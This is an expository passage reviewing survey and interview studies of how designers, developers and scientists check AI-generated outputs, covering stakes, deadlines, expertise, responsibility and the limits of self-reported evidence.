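The evidence about designers comes mostly from students. In *SuperSkillsStack* (2026), design students wrote that AI suggestions often sounded convincing but didn't suit the people they were designing for. One group drew up a checklist for judging whether a suggestion was feasible, fitted what they had learned in interviews, and answered the design brief. The last two criteria compare the output with something the AI didn't produce, as a scientist's hand calculation does.

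Students in *Tracing the Invisible* (2025) complained about images with the wrong colours or style. They also found uses for outputs they didn't like, and one team said the AI's uninspired names had given them ideas for better ones. A designer can therefore reject an output and still find it useful, which a count of accepted outputs would not show. The students were describing their own judgement and may have wanted to sound discerning.

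*Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) interviewed working designers about an AI that scores advertisements. One designer said they now rarely disagreed with the scores and took a high score as a sign that an advertisement would be effective, even if they thought otherwise. Some of their colleagues left judgments of effectiveness to the AI and kept responsibility for how the design looked. That division makes sense if the scores predict sales, but a designer can't tell whether they do by looking at the advertisement.

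### Why people check more or less

People say they check more carefully when a mistake would matter. Participants in the survey by Lee and colleagues mentioned avoiding bad outcomes as one reason to think critically, and they tended to rely on the AI for routine, low-stakes tasks. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a larger possible loss justifies a check that takes more effort.

People can also respond to high stakes by not giving the work to an AI. In the survey by Huang, Reyna and colleagues, eight developers said agents were unsuitable for high-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks, and none said they were suitable. For small and simple tasks, 33 said agents were suitable and one said they were unsuitable. Studies of how people check AI output therefore leave out some of the most delicate work, because people did it themselves.

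Deadlines, by contrast, discourage checking. Lee and colleagues list time pressure among the barriers to critical thinking, along with the feeling that checking isn't part of one's job. One of the researchers who program admitted that the longer and more complicated the code became, "the less I read it". Longer code has more room for faults, but readers notice the extra reading time sooner than the added risk.

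Expertise makes a given check quicker and more likely to succeed. Experts may therefore check more, because checking is worth the effort, or spend less time on it, because a glance seems enough. Researchers who watched developers saw both. People without expertise may want to check but not know how. Lee and colleagues found that participants had difficulty improving the AI's answers in unfamiliar subjects.

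Responsibility gives people a reason to check even when they expect the output to be right. One developer told Huang, Reyna and colleagues that they reviewed the agent's work independently because they were responsible for everything they delivered. Someone who makes an app only for themselves has no customer to answer to, but scientists owe something to the readers of their papers. Even so, a second person checked the code in only 2% of the scientists' accounts, so the duty usually fell to whoever had asked the AI for the code.

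None of these surveys varied the stakes or the deadline to see whether people checked differently. They report the reasons people gave, and people don't always know why they stopped reading. The maze experiments offer some independent support, because larger rewards reduced over-reliance.

### Who answers, and what they can't report

Each survey reached people who were easier to find, or keener to answer, than the average user of AI:

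| Respondents | How researchers found them |
|---|---|
| Researchers who program | Mailing lists and online groups for scientific programming |
| 99 professional developers | Emails to 4,141 people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, of whom 6% replied |
| 162 vibe coders | A website for recruiting survey participants, after screening questions |
| 319 users of AI at work | The same website, limited to people who used AI at least weekly |
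| 163 Finnish software professionals | Personal contacts, LinkedIn advertisements, mailing lists and chat groups |

The researchers' accounts also came only from people who were still using AI for programming. Anyone who had stopped because checking took too long would have answered different questions. Surveys of current users may therefore understate the burden of checking.

Self-reports are good evidence of what people consider a sufficient check and whom they think they answer to, but poor evidence of effort, since "I reviewed it" could describe two seconds of reading or an hour. They can't give a detection rate, because people don't know about the faults they missed. A respondent who looked at a plot and accepted it may have been right, or may have accepted a plot of the wrong data, and would give the same account in either case.

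The Finnish study may explain more about people's reasons. Määttä and colleagues registered their plan in July 2026, after collecting 163 survey responses between December 2025 and February 2026. The plan describes the survey but gives no findings about how respondents check code, which are due to be published separately. They next plan to interview 20 to 50 professionals, starting with survey respondents who offered to talk further.

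Some of the interviews will use laddering, in which the interviewer keeps asking why. A developer might say that they never let an AI review AI-written code. Asked why, they might answer that they would lose track of what the code does. If the interviewer then asks why that matters, they might say that knowing what the code does is part of being a professional. A developer whose final reason is a company rule would probably stop checking as soon as the rule changed, while one who sees checking as a matter of integrity might continue even when the AI is nearly always right.
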